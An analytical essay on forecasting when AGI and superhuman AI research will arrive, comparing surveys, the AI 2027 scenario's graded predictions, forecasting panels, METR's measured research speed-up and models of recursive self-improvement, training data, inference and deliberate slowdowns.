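Researchers can think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and still expect it soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. About 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough. But 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52% and 66% add up to 118%, at least 18% of respondents must have held both views. The poll is small, but it gives a reason not to treat the need for a breakthrough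 as a forecast of 2050 or later.

### How fast would adoption be?

Slow adoption has little direct effect on when a capable system first exists, but it can delay deployment and social effects by decades. People who expect fast adoption argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could remove obstacles to its own adoption. People had to work out how to reorganise factories around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could learn a company's procedures on the job and adapt to them. Once some companies adopted it, their competitors would have to follow. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which suggests that distribution, at least, is no longer much of an obstacle.

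The opposing argument is that signing up for AI is easier than using it productively. Productivity rose across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. More intelligent software does not by itself remove the delays caused by regulation, liability questions and public opposition, or the need for robots and buildings in much physical work.

The studies in Sarma and colleagues' review do not settle the disagreement. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of the Danish labour market found that AI had minimal effects up to early 2024. Both studies cover AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Small early effects would also fit either view, because companies often need years to reorganise before they benefit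 from a general-purpose technology.

The argument for fast adoption depends on AI that can handle its own introduction, which nobody has yet observed. Until there is evidence of that, it is more reasonable to assume a delay of years between capability and wide use, though the delay may be shorter than electricity's. Slow adoption could also push back the dates when new capabilities arrive, because companies would earn less and could buy fewer chips for the next system.

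### Does a feedback loop matter for the date?

The third dispute in Sarma and colleagues' review is about how quickly AI improves after it reaches human level. One group expects a gradual takeoff, because AI that speeds up research moderately should come before AI that speeds it up greatly, and people would notice the earlier stages. Another expects a rapid takeoff, because a company could automate its own research and go through several generations of AI before outsiders saw any of them. A third group expects bottlenecks to persist. It thinks a decade or more could pass between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence, because ideas get harder to find or AI cannot easily speed up the supply of hardware and data.

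Some of the disagreement again comes from defining terms differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls anything from months to years "moderate". Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which most people would not call slow.

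The loop explains much less of the disagreement about when coding will be automated than about when superintelligence will arrive. In Kwa's equations, removing the loop delays 99% automation of AI research by only about nine months. After that point, growth in human staff matters less, and the result depends much more on whether AI's own research accelerates. Forecasters who all expect automated coding around 2030 can therefore still differ by a decade on the dates of later milestones.

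The researchers surveyed in 2023 considered the loop plausible but did not expect it to act quickly. Their median answer gave an even chance to the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. But they gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after machines could do every task, and a 60% chance after thirty years. These answers fit the bottleneck view better than the rapid one, although there was even less evidence about self-acceleration then than there is now.

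### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

Since many assumptions can move a date by years, it might seem reassuring that several recent models point to the late 2020s or early 2030s. How reassuring it is depends on whether their errors are independent. For n forecasts that are equally reliable and whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasts is:

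n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent forecasts, and with a correlation of 0.8, about as much as 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for models of AI progress, but there are good reasons to think it is high.

METR's time horizon is an input to AI 2027's timelines model, the AI Futures Model and the forecast of a compute slowdown. The corrected versions of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts use Epoch AI's data on computing power and algorithms, and Epoch's capabilities index is central to the calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Davidson's model and *GATE* base their compute requirements on the same kind of reasoning as Cotra's.

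An error in one of these sources would move several forecasts together. If algorithmic efficiency has doubled each year instead of tripling, the corrected date in the worked example for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor moves from 2031 to 2033, and the corrected version of Davidson's model would also give a later date. The two would still agree, but both would have been wrong for the same reason.

The modellers rely on shared data, and Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies also belong to overlapping social networks and have some of the same incentives. They add that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models. They treat company investment as a separate signal, but it is not fully independent of the forecasts. Forecasts of early AGI can encourage companies to buy more chips, and modellers then use the resulting growth in computing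 power as an input to the next forecast.

Respondents to the survey of AI researchers and members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel relied less directly on these datasets, although they may well know the published models. Their medians of 2042 and 2050 are one to two decades later than those of most recent models. The later dates are not necessarily better, because the survey answers are old and the panel used a demanding definition. Still, the agreement on a date around 2030 is largely confined to models that share data.

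## How have the forecasts turned out so far?

None of the models' main milestones, such as an automated coder or AGI, has clearly arrived, so nobody can score the forecasts of those events yet. People can already check a model's inputs. Cotra, for example, was roughly right about spending but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. People can also check intermediate results, such as benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue, and whether forecasters keep revising their dates in the same direction. None of these checks can establish when the milestones will arrive, because a model can predict computing power correctly and still be wrong about how capable it will make AI systems.

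### AI 2027 against events

The AI 2027 scenario of April 2025 is unusually easy to grade because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compares how fast each quantity changed with how fast the scenario predicted it would. A score of 50% means that the quantity changed half as fast as predicted. Overall, the project estimated that progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

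| Quantity | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, compared with the graph the authors published | – | 66% of the predicted pace |
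| 80% time horizon, compared with a central path of their model | – | 104% of the predicted pace |

The two grades for the time horizon differ because the published graph contained an error. The higher grade is a fair assessment of the model, but the lower one better reflects the accuracy of the forecast that the public saw.

The forecast for AI's contribution to software research also scored badly. The authors wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and they overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. By the end of that year, they thought AI's help had only reached the level they had originally assumed for early 2025. One of them explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflected this revised estimate, rather than slow growth.

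The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the authors consider less informative than direct signs of ability. That is a sensible reason to average by category, but the choice changes the implied date of takeoff. The scenario has takeoff beginning in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin in December 2027, and at 84%, in May 2027.

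In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase may be because the new grading left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. The project also listed failures that a measure of pace does not capture. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened, and American companies' security was weaker than predicted. The largest numerical error was in the prediction of AI's prominence in public opinion, where the survey used for grading showed no progress.

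Authors who grade their own forecasts choose the measures, estimate some of the results and decide what vague sentences meant. One reader asked how the AI 2027 team could grade a prediction about the leading company's advantage without saying which company was leading. The team also marked as correct some statements that were already true at publication, though it admitted that these were easy. There is little sign that the team was lenient overall. An outsider's review in September 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable than the team's own grading and found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions only about a month late. A month's delay after six months means that progress was at about 83% of the predicted pace.

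The grade also doesn't measure how well the authors forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario has it in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028, later than in AI 2027 but much earlier than Lifland expected.

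### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) for forecasts that can be checked within a few years. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of these forecasts, along with Todd’s own as a panel member, with events up to October 2026.

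| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Averages well below Todd's own 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's own 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most expected 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters expected $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
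| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |

Superforecasters underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He attributes his own early errors partly to assuming that the faster trend since 2024 would fall back towards the older one. The time-horizon forecast fits that explanation. It implied that the horizon would grow from 15 minutes in March 2025 to three hours at the end of 2026, doubling about every six months, which is close to the long-run rate. The horizon reached three hours in April 2026, having doubled every 3.6 months.

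Todd's other explanation is that people misread percentages. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and the same proportional progress would take it from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds two points each time will greatly overestimate how long it takes to get through the middle of the scale.

These results are strong evidence that the panel was too cautious about benchmarks, but the five rows are not fully independent, because the same few AI systems produced most of the results. Todd also chose which questions to discuss. Other forecasters overestimated progress on at least one benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines an AI Digest survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025, when it was actually 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Most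 forecasters expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

The largest miss may be in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, which could take years, but if it holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. The same survey gives 2042 for machines that can do every task. An error about mathematics doesn't carry over directly to tasks whose results are harder to check, but it is a reason to trust the 2042 date less.

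The time horizon at the end of 2026 will be a better test because the forecasts for it are so far apart. The panel forecast three hours, while the central path for AI 2027 reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after April, it would be about 14 hours in December, between the two forecasts and far from both.

### A speed-up that the model gave less than 4%

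New evidence contradicted the AI Futures Model in November 2026, less than three months after its latest update. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the investigation took 11 weeks and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

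METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure and puts it five months ahead of AI 2027. That scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, but software research is only one source of progress. If it normally supplies half, a 1.9-fold speed-up there makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast, which is below the 1.7 estimate.

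Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Its authors now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

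The more reliable the measurement is, the more this should count against the old model. Suppose a rival model had given the same speed-up a 20% chance. If METR is certainly right, the result favours the rival by five to one. If METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not, the ratio falls to less than two to one.

Some doubt about the estimate is reasonable. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's researchers are very uncertain how to interpret what they saw. The estimate also relies on unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but notes that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace.

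The speed-up also doesn't show that AI research has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the strength of the feedback loop at 0.56, which would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast without passing that threshold. The November update's forecast for 2027 may still be right, but the measured speed-up is also consistent with slower outcomes. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

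### When is a revised date an error?

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025, then began moving them earlier in April 2026. The November update continued that shift. Dates from surveys and prediction platforms, by contrast, were moving earlier over a longer period that included 2025.

| Forecast | Median dates, with the time of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, every task | 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) |
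| Survey of AI researchers, every occupation | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (2024) |
| Metaculus, AGI | About 2070 (2020), about 2033 (early 2026) |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | About 2027 (early 2025), about 2030 (late 2025) |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 (December 2025), mid-2028 (April 2026), November 2027 (August 2026) |
| Lifland, automated coder | Early 2032 (December 2025), mid-2030 (April 2026), January 2030 (August 2026) |

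The August dates, from the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, are the forecasters' overall judgements. Kokotajlo's May 2028 came from the simplest uplift calculation alone.

A forecaster who never changed a date would be ignoring evidence. Some revisions follow from the passage of time alone. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the median wait is always about 6.6 years. Each year without the milestone then moves the median date a year later, although the forecaster has learned nothing surprising and made no mistake.

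A long series of revisions in one direction is more suspicious. If a forecaster expects to give a higher probability next year that AGI will arrive by 2035, they should raise that probability now. Upward and downward revisions should therefore roughly cancel out over time. The surveys and Metaculus have moved in the same direction by decades, which suggests that their participants reacted too slowly. But the survey evidence is limited, because there were only two changes between rounds and the respondents were partly different people. Sarma and colleagues regard the later dates that some forecasters gave in 2025 as a healthy sign that they respond to evidence. They also point out that even Kokotajlo's date of 2030 was far earlier than the dates of 2050 or later that were common five years before.

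thezvi suspects that forecasters were slow to make the November revisions. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. In August, Lifland thought his 2030 date for the superhuman coder looked better than his old model's date of December 2028, but by November he expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027. That change is reasonable if METR's report was a surprise, but someone who had believed Anthropic's figures would have needed a smaller correction.

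### RAND's criticisms

Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review, doubt that success on short-term questions is good evidence that forecasts of AGI will be accurate. One study of 95 earlier predictions about AI found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Without a record of resolved AGI forecasts, we can't tell whether AI researchers' technical knowledge matters more than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. In the panel results, experts had a small advantage on questions a year or two ahead.

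Benchmarks also quickly stop being informative. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, when it was released in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and leading systems then clustered in the high 80s. FrontierMath has nearly reached the same point, so the panel's forecasts for later years can provide little more information. High scores can also exaggerate ability. In one experiment, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced a result. If AI has solved open problems, leaked answers cannot explain those successes.

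Critics are right that few outsiders test the influential models, but some have. A physicist found serious faults in the model behind AI 2027, and Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with later data. These were individual efforts, whereas Sarma and colleagues want the sustained checking that is normal for climate or economic models, done by people independent of the organisations whose future the models predict.

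Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target for the industry, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. A warning can instead help prevent or delay what it predicts. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, and other leading companies supported him. If the companies slow down and AI then reaches a milestone late, that won't show that the AI Futures Project's dates were wrong, because they assume no deliberate slowdown. This assumption makes the forecasts clearer but also harder to refute.

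### What would a fair test on past data require?

A fair test would give the model only what was known at the starting date. METR has since changed its task suite and corrected old time horizons, so using the corrected values would give the model information that nobody had at the time. The tester would also have to keep the original parameters or choose new ones by a rule fixed in advance.

The tester should then run the model twice, once with the growth in computing power that its author forecast and once with the growth that occurred. If only the second run matches events, the author misjudged the inputs but got the relationship between compute and ability roughly right. If neither matches, a better forecast of computing power would not have been enough to make the model accurate. The tester should also compare a simple trend line with events, since a model with 33 parameters ought to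 predict them better than a trend line does.

Scoring only a forecast's median would waste most of the information. When a result occurs, a model that gave it a 4% chance should lose more credit than one that gave it 20%, and a model's 90% intervals should contain about nine in ten results. Testing this takes many results that do not all depend on the same AI systems. Forecasts also have to define their terms precisely. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but wishes it had defined the milestone better and added predictions for the years before it.

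*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade. For each verdict, the outside grader states what evidence would reverse it, which makes it harder to change the standard later.

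Only data from 2025 and 2026 can test models of automated research, because AI did very little research before then. Testing also requires a measure that still works at the levels forecast. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could show that the 80% time horizon had passed the panel's figure of three hours, but not that it had reached AI 2027's figure of 120 hours.

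## What do the published models leave out?

Testing a model against past data can reveal a wrong number, but it probably won't reveal that the model leaves out an input that was never scarce. For most of the past decade, for example, developers who built a larger network could also collect more text to train it, so a model that counted only compute lost little accuracy by ignoring training data.

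### Training data

Most of the models don't include data as a separate variable. Cotra's formula gives the number of training examples a network needs, but only to calculate the computation needed to process them, and it assumes the examples will be available. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. The richer versions of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* come closest to including data. They treat it as a separate input to AI ability, and higher income from AI pays for more of it.

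The scaling law for pretraining gives an idea of how much a shortage of text could matter. In this law, one part of the avoidable error shrinks with network size and the other with the amount of text. Suppose both parts shrink with an exponent of 0.37, the value that controlled experiments give for text. A developer who divides compute optimally then makes the two parts equal. If the supply of text stops growing at that point, even an infinitely large network can remove only half of the avoidable error. With plenty of text, halving the error would take about 42 times as much compute, or a little over two years of growth at a factor of five a year. All later growth in pretraining compute would therefore reduce the error only about as much as two years of the old trend.

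This is close to the worst case, because it ignores synthetic data and better ways of learning from the same text. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each word of training text. If that continues, developers may never run short of data. Data could even move the forecast dates earlier, since an economy that uses more AI also produces more data to train it on. Ordinary text seems more likely to move the dates later than earlier, while practice tasks, which AI systems could help design, could move them in either direction.

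### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models, with striking results where answers are easy to check. But the standard public scaling law describes only pretraining. Companies have published little about how ability grows with reinforcement learning, so outsiders don't know how much a model would improve with ten times as much of it.

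A model based on effective compute has to treat an operation spent on reinforcement learning as equal to one spent on pretraining. Forecasts based on time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index include the effects of reinforcement learning, because both measure finished systems. But they can't separate a lasting trend from a one-time shift of compute into a new kind of training. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows 20-fold a year, while total training compute grows fivefold. Its share quadruples every year and would reach 100% after 3.3 years, so its growth has to slow to fivefold by then. A forecaster who extended the trend from those three years would predict a date that is too early.

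This training could also require much more computation as tasks get longer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the system gets a score only when it finishes a task. If it needs as many attempts at eight-hour tasks as at one-minute tasks, and works at the same speed on both, the longer tasks take 480 times as much computation. Cotra's model, the oldest of the main ones, comes closest to including this increase because its effective horizon represents it.

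The direction of the error depends on whether systems trained on short tasks can do long ones. If they can, reinforcement learning brings dates forward compared with a forecast based on pretraining alone; otherwise, progress slows as tasks get longer. The fast growth of time horizons since 2024 supports the first possibility for tasks of up to several hours, but is only weak evidence about tasks that take months.

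### Training compute or inference compute?

A company can also get better results from a finished system by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Cotra's compute requirement covers only training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves inference out of its measure of compute. *GATE* comes closest to including this, since investment in the model pays for computation to both train and deploy AI, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

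In *GATE*, 100 times the inference compute can make up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold shortfall is about one year of growth, so a company willing to pay 100 times the usual running cost could demonstrate an ability about a year early. At the model's limit, a 300-fold shortfall, the company could demonstrate it about 2.4 years early, at 90,000 times the usual running cost.

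Including inference therefore brings forward the date when some system first does the work, but not the date when a company can afford thousands of copies. Heavy inference may even delay the second date by taking chips away from training. Davidson's definition of automation avoids some of this ambiguity because it requires enough computing power to run all the copies.

Inference also creates a feedback loop that the simpler models lack. Better AI can find cheaper ways to run AI, which lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the training methods. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds this loop to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In simplified notation, the condition is:

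core loop + (p × q) / g > 1

Here p is the long-run percentage gain in training efficiency from 1% more effective inference compute, and q is the percentage by which 1% better training methods speed up inference research by making AI more capable. The term g measures how far inference research falls short of sustaining an acceleration on its own.

The calibrated value for the core loop is 0.56. With illustrative values of 0.3 for p, 0.4 for q and 0.25 for g, the total is 0.56 + 0.48, or 1.04, so progress would accelerate even though the core loop is too weak to cause this on its own. If p is only 0.05, the total is 0.64.

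An experiment by METR suggests that p is low. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run on a single problem, so newer agents or other problems could give different results.

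### Can AI research accelerate without the economy?

Nearly all of the models measure AI ability with a single number, which determines both how much AI helps with research and how much it adds to the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead separates *narrow* abilities, which improve algorithms, from *broad* abilities, which raise economic output. In the basic version of its model, only narrow abilities feed back into AI research.

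Let F be the strength of all the feedback through narrow abilities, measured as the percentage increase in the yearly improvement of algorithms when algorithmic efficiency is 1% higher. Algorithmic progress sustains its own acceleration if:

F > 1

Broad abilities also depend on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms. If w is the percentage change in that gain when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, broad abilities accelerate only if:

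F + w > 1

Suppose F is 1.2 and w is −0.3. The first condition holds, but the second fails because their sum is 0.9. The table shows the result when every starting value is 1.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency | Gain in broad ability from each 1% improvement | Growth rate of broad ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

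Research inside an AI company could keep accelerating while AI improves more slowly than before outside it. This could happen if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result, but other work requires data that nobody has collected.

The division is less clear in practice. An acceleration might cover everything that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and software, and would then affect the economy very unevenly. Narrow research could also produce a broad advance. For example, an AI system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a method for learning from very few examples, or for continually updating a system's parameters while people use it. In that case w could become positive.

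Davidson's model partly includes the distinction, because it allows AI research to be easier to automate than other work. The AI Futures Model tracks coding and research taste separately but converts them into general ability only roughly. Adding the distinction would barely change the predicted date of an automated coder. It would probably make the predicted dates for transformative AI and superintelligence later and widen their ranges.

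Evidence from businesses is consistent with a gap between narrow and broad abilities. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. During part of those past three years, the amount of code merged per Anthropic engineer rose eightfold. But slow adoption would produce the same pattern even if AI could already do work other than coding, so we can't infer the value of w from the survey.

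### Eight limitations and one number

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, interviewed experts about what still prevents AI from automating most cognitive work. The full study, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, identifies eight limitations of AI systems as of September 2025. AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, groups them under six headings and suggests what progress on each would look like.

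| Limitation | Possible sign of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to check | AI wins an essay prize or a similar contest with human judges |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software |
| Complex, changing environments | Better results in field tests |
| Reliability | Fewer errors in long chains of reasoning, and fewer false statements |
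| Learning on the job | Systems that update their own parameters in real use |
| Original insight | Leading journals accept papers written by AI |

A single number for ability doesn't show whether these limitations disappear together. Suppose automating most cognitive work requires overcoming all eight, and each has a 50% chance of disappearing by 2030. If one cause determines all of them, the chance of automation by 2030 is also 50%. If they are independent, the chance is 0.5 to the power 8, or 0.4%. Even if each had a 90% chance, the overall chance would be only 43% if they were independent.

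Some of AI's limitations can be overcome together, while others need separate work. Heitmann and colleagues attribute much of the past progress to greater computing power, which helps with several limitations at once, but they are uncertain how much of the remaining progress will need new research ideas. The AI 2027 timelines model, with its list of gaps, comes closest to treating the limitations separately, although it adds up the time for each gap instead of letting companies work on several at once. Treating limitations separately generally makes the predicted dates later, because AI can't automate the whole job until it gains the last ability the job requires.

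Averages cause a similar problem. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* scores systems on ten broad abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, and finds GPT-5 roughly halfway to AGI. A system could be halfway to AGI by scoring 50% on every ability, or by scoring 100% on five and zero on the rest. The second kind of system could do some jobs perfectly but would be useless for any job that needed all ten.

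Part of AISI's list is already out of date. In October 2025, people still had an advantage over AI on tasks longer than a few hours, and AISI extrapolated METR's trend to month-long tasks by 2030. Four months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If mathematicians validate OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, it will also be hard to argue that AI has no original insights, at least in mathematics.

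Performance in realistic settings may improve more slowly. Anthropic's Project Vend, for example, put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine, and the model failed to make a profit. Small errors also accumulate over a long job. If a system completes each step correctly 99% of the time and doesn't correct its errors, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

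The published models are probably weakest on learning after release. They assign each system a fixed ability, and a time horizon measures that system on separate tasks. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) argues against treating AI systems as frozen at release, because memory features already change how they behave in use. Forecast dates would move earlier if systems learn well on the job, since they could be more useful after a month than any test at release would suggest. If such learning needs a breakthrough, the dates would move later. Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without learning on the job. Their view carries some weight because AISI mainly interviewed people who expect scaling language models to be enough.

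### Deliberate slowdowns

None of the main models predicts whether companies or governments will decide to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project now assumes that they won't. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any intervention by the UK government, because officials are supposed to use the scenarios to test policies.

The omission of political barriers became more important in 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and other leading companies supported him. Local opposition has also had some effect. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of the year, and projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over the past three years, according to figures from The Economist cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper also gives political barriers more weight because the Trump administration, which had earlier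 taken a hands-off approach, responded to Claude Mythos with policy measures.

So far the cancellations look small beside total investment. Their three-year total is about 12% of what the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. If computing power were tripling each year, permanently losing 12% of it would put the world only about six weeks behind schedule. Developers can also move a cancelled project elsewhere.

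A modeller can represent a slowdown as a delay of a fixed number of months or as a lower rate of growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is the easiest model to adapt for a lower rate of growth. It comes with a web tool that converts any path of computing power into a path of time horizons. In the model, time horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth, whether or not the slowdown is deliberate.

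The table shows how many months it takes for the horizon to reach each length. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes that the horizon normally doubles every four months.

| Time horizon | No slowdown | Six-month pause | Half the growth rate for one year | Half the growth rate permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 15 | 21 | 21 | 30 |
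| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 30 | 36 | 36 | 59 |

A temporary slowdown delays both milestones equally, but a permanent one delays the more distant milestone about twice as long as the nearer one. Forecasters who expect a short pause should therefore shift the whole forecast a few months later, while those who expect lasting limits should lower the growth rate.

A pause may delay a company by less than the length of the pause. Suppose a company stops all training and research for six months but keeps installing chips. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the company loses half a year of algorithmic progress but can use all of its new chips when it resumes. It is then only about two and a half months behind, measured at the usual growth rate of effective compute. If the company also stops buying chips, it falls the full six months behind.

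The effect of a pause also depends on who takes part. If the leading company pauses for six months and a rival is three months behind, the rival builds the first automated coder three months later than the leader would have. A company that finishes a model but doesn't release it may not delay the first appearance of an ability, but it does delay deployment and gives up revenue that could have paid for the next system.

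Adding deliberate slowdowns to a model is unlikely to make its forecast earlier, unless limits in one country lead a rival to invest more. The size of the effect depends on politics, and modellers can handle this most honestly by publishing forecast dates for several possible slowdowns alongside the date with no slowdown.

### What laboratories could publish

Companies already record many of the missing quantities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists data that companies could share. The table orders the most useful items roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

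| What a company could publish | What it would determine | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Existing records |
| Compute used after pretraining | Scaling of reinforcement learning | Existing records |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Growth of research effort, and the weight of each input | Company accounts |
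| Spending on data | Growth of data as an input | Company accounts; suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI could provide part of it |
| Managers' estimates of progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both | Whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute | A survey |
| AI agents' results on real training problems at different budgets | How much AI adds to research | Inference and experimental compute |
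| Gains from the same algorithms at several scales | Whether better algorithms help without more compute | Additional training runs |
| Progress of teams given random amounts of staff and compute | Whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute | A costly experiment |

In the last row, a company could reduce the cost by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour.

Spending shares are especially valuable because they also reveal elasticities. A company that wants the most progress for its money buys each input until another dollar would achieve as much elsewhere. If a company does this and spends 20% of its research budget on running AI, a 1% increase in that input raises research effort by 0.2%. Even if the company has misjudged what it needs, the shares still show what its managers believe it needs.

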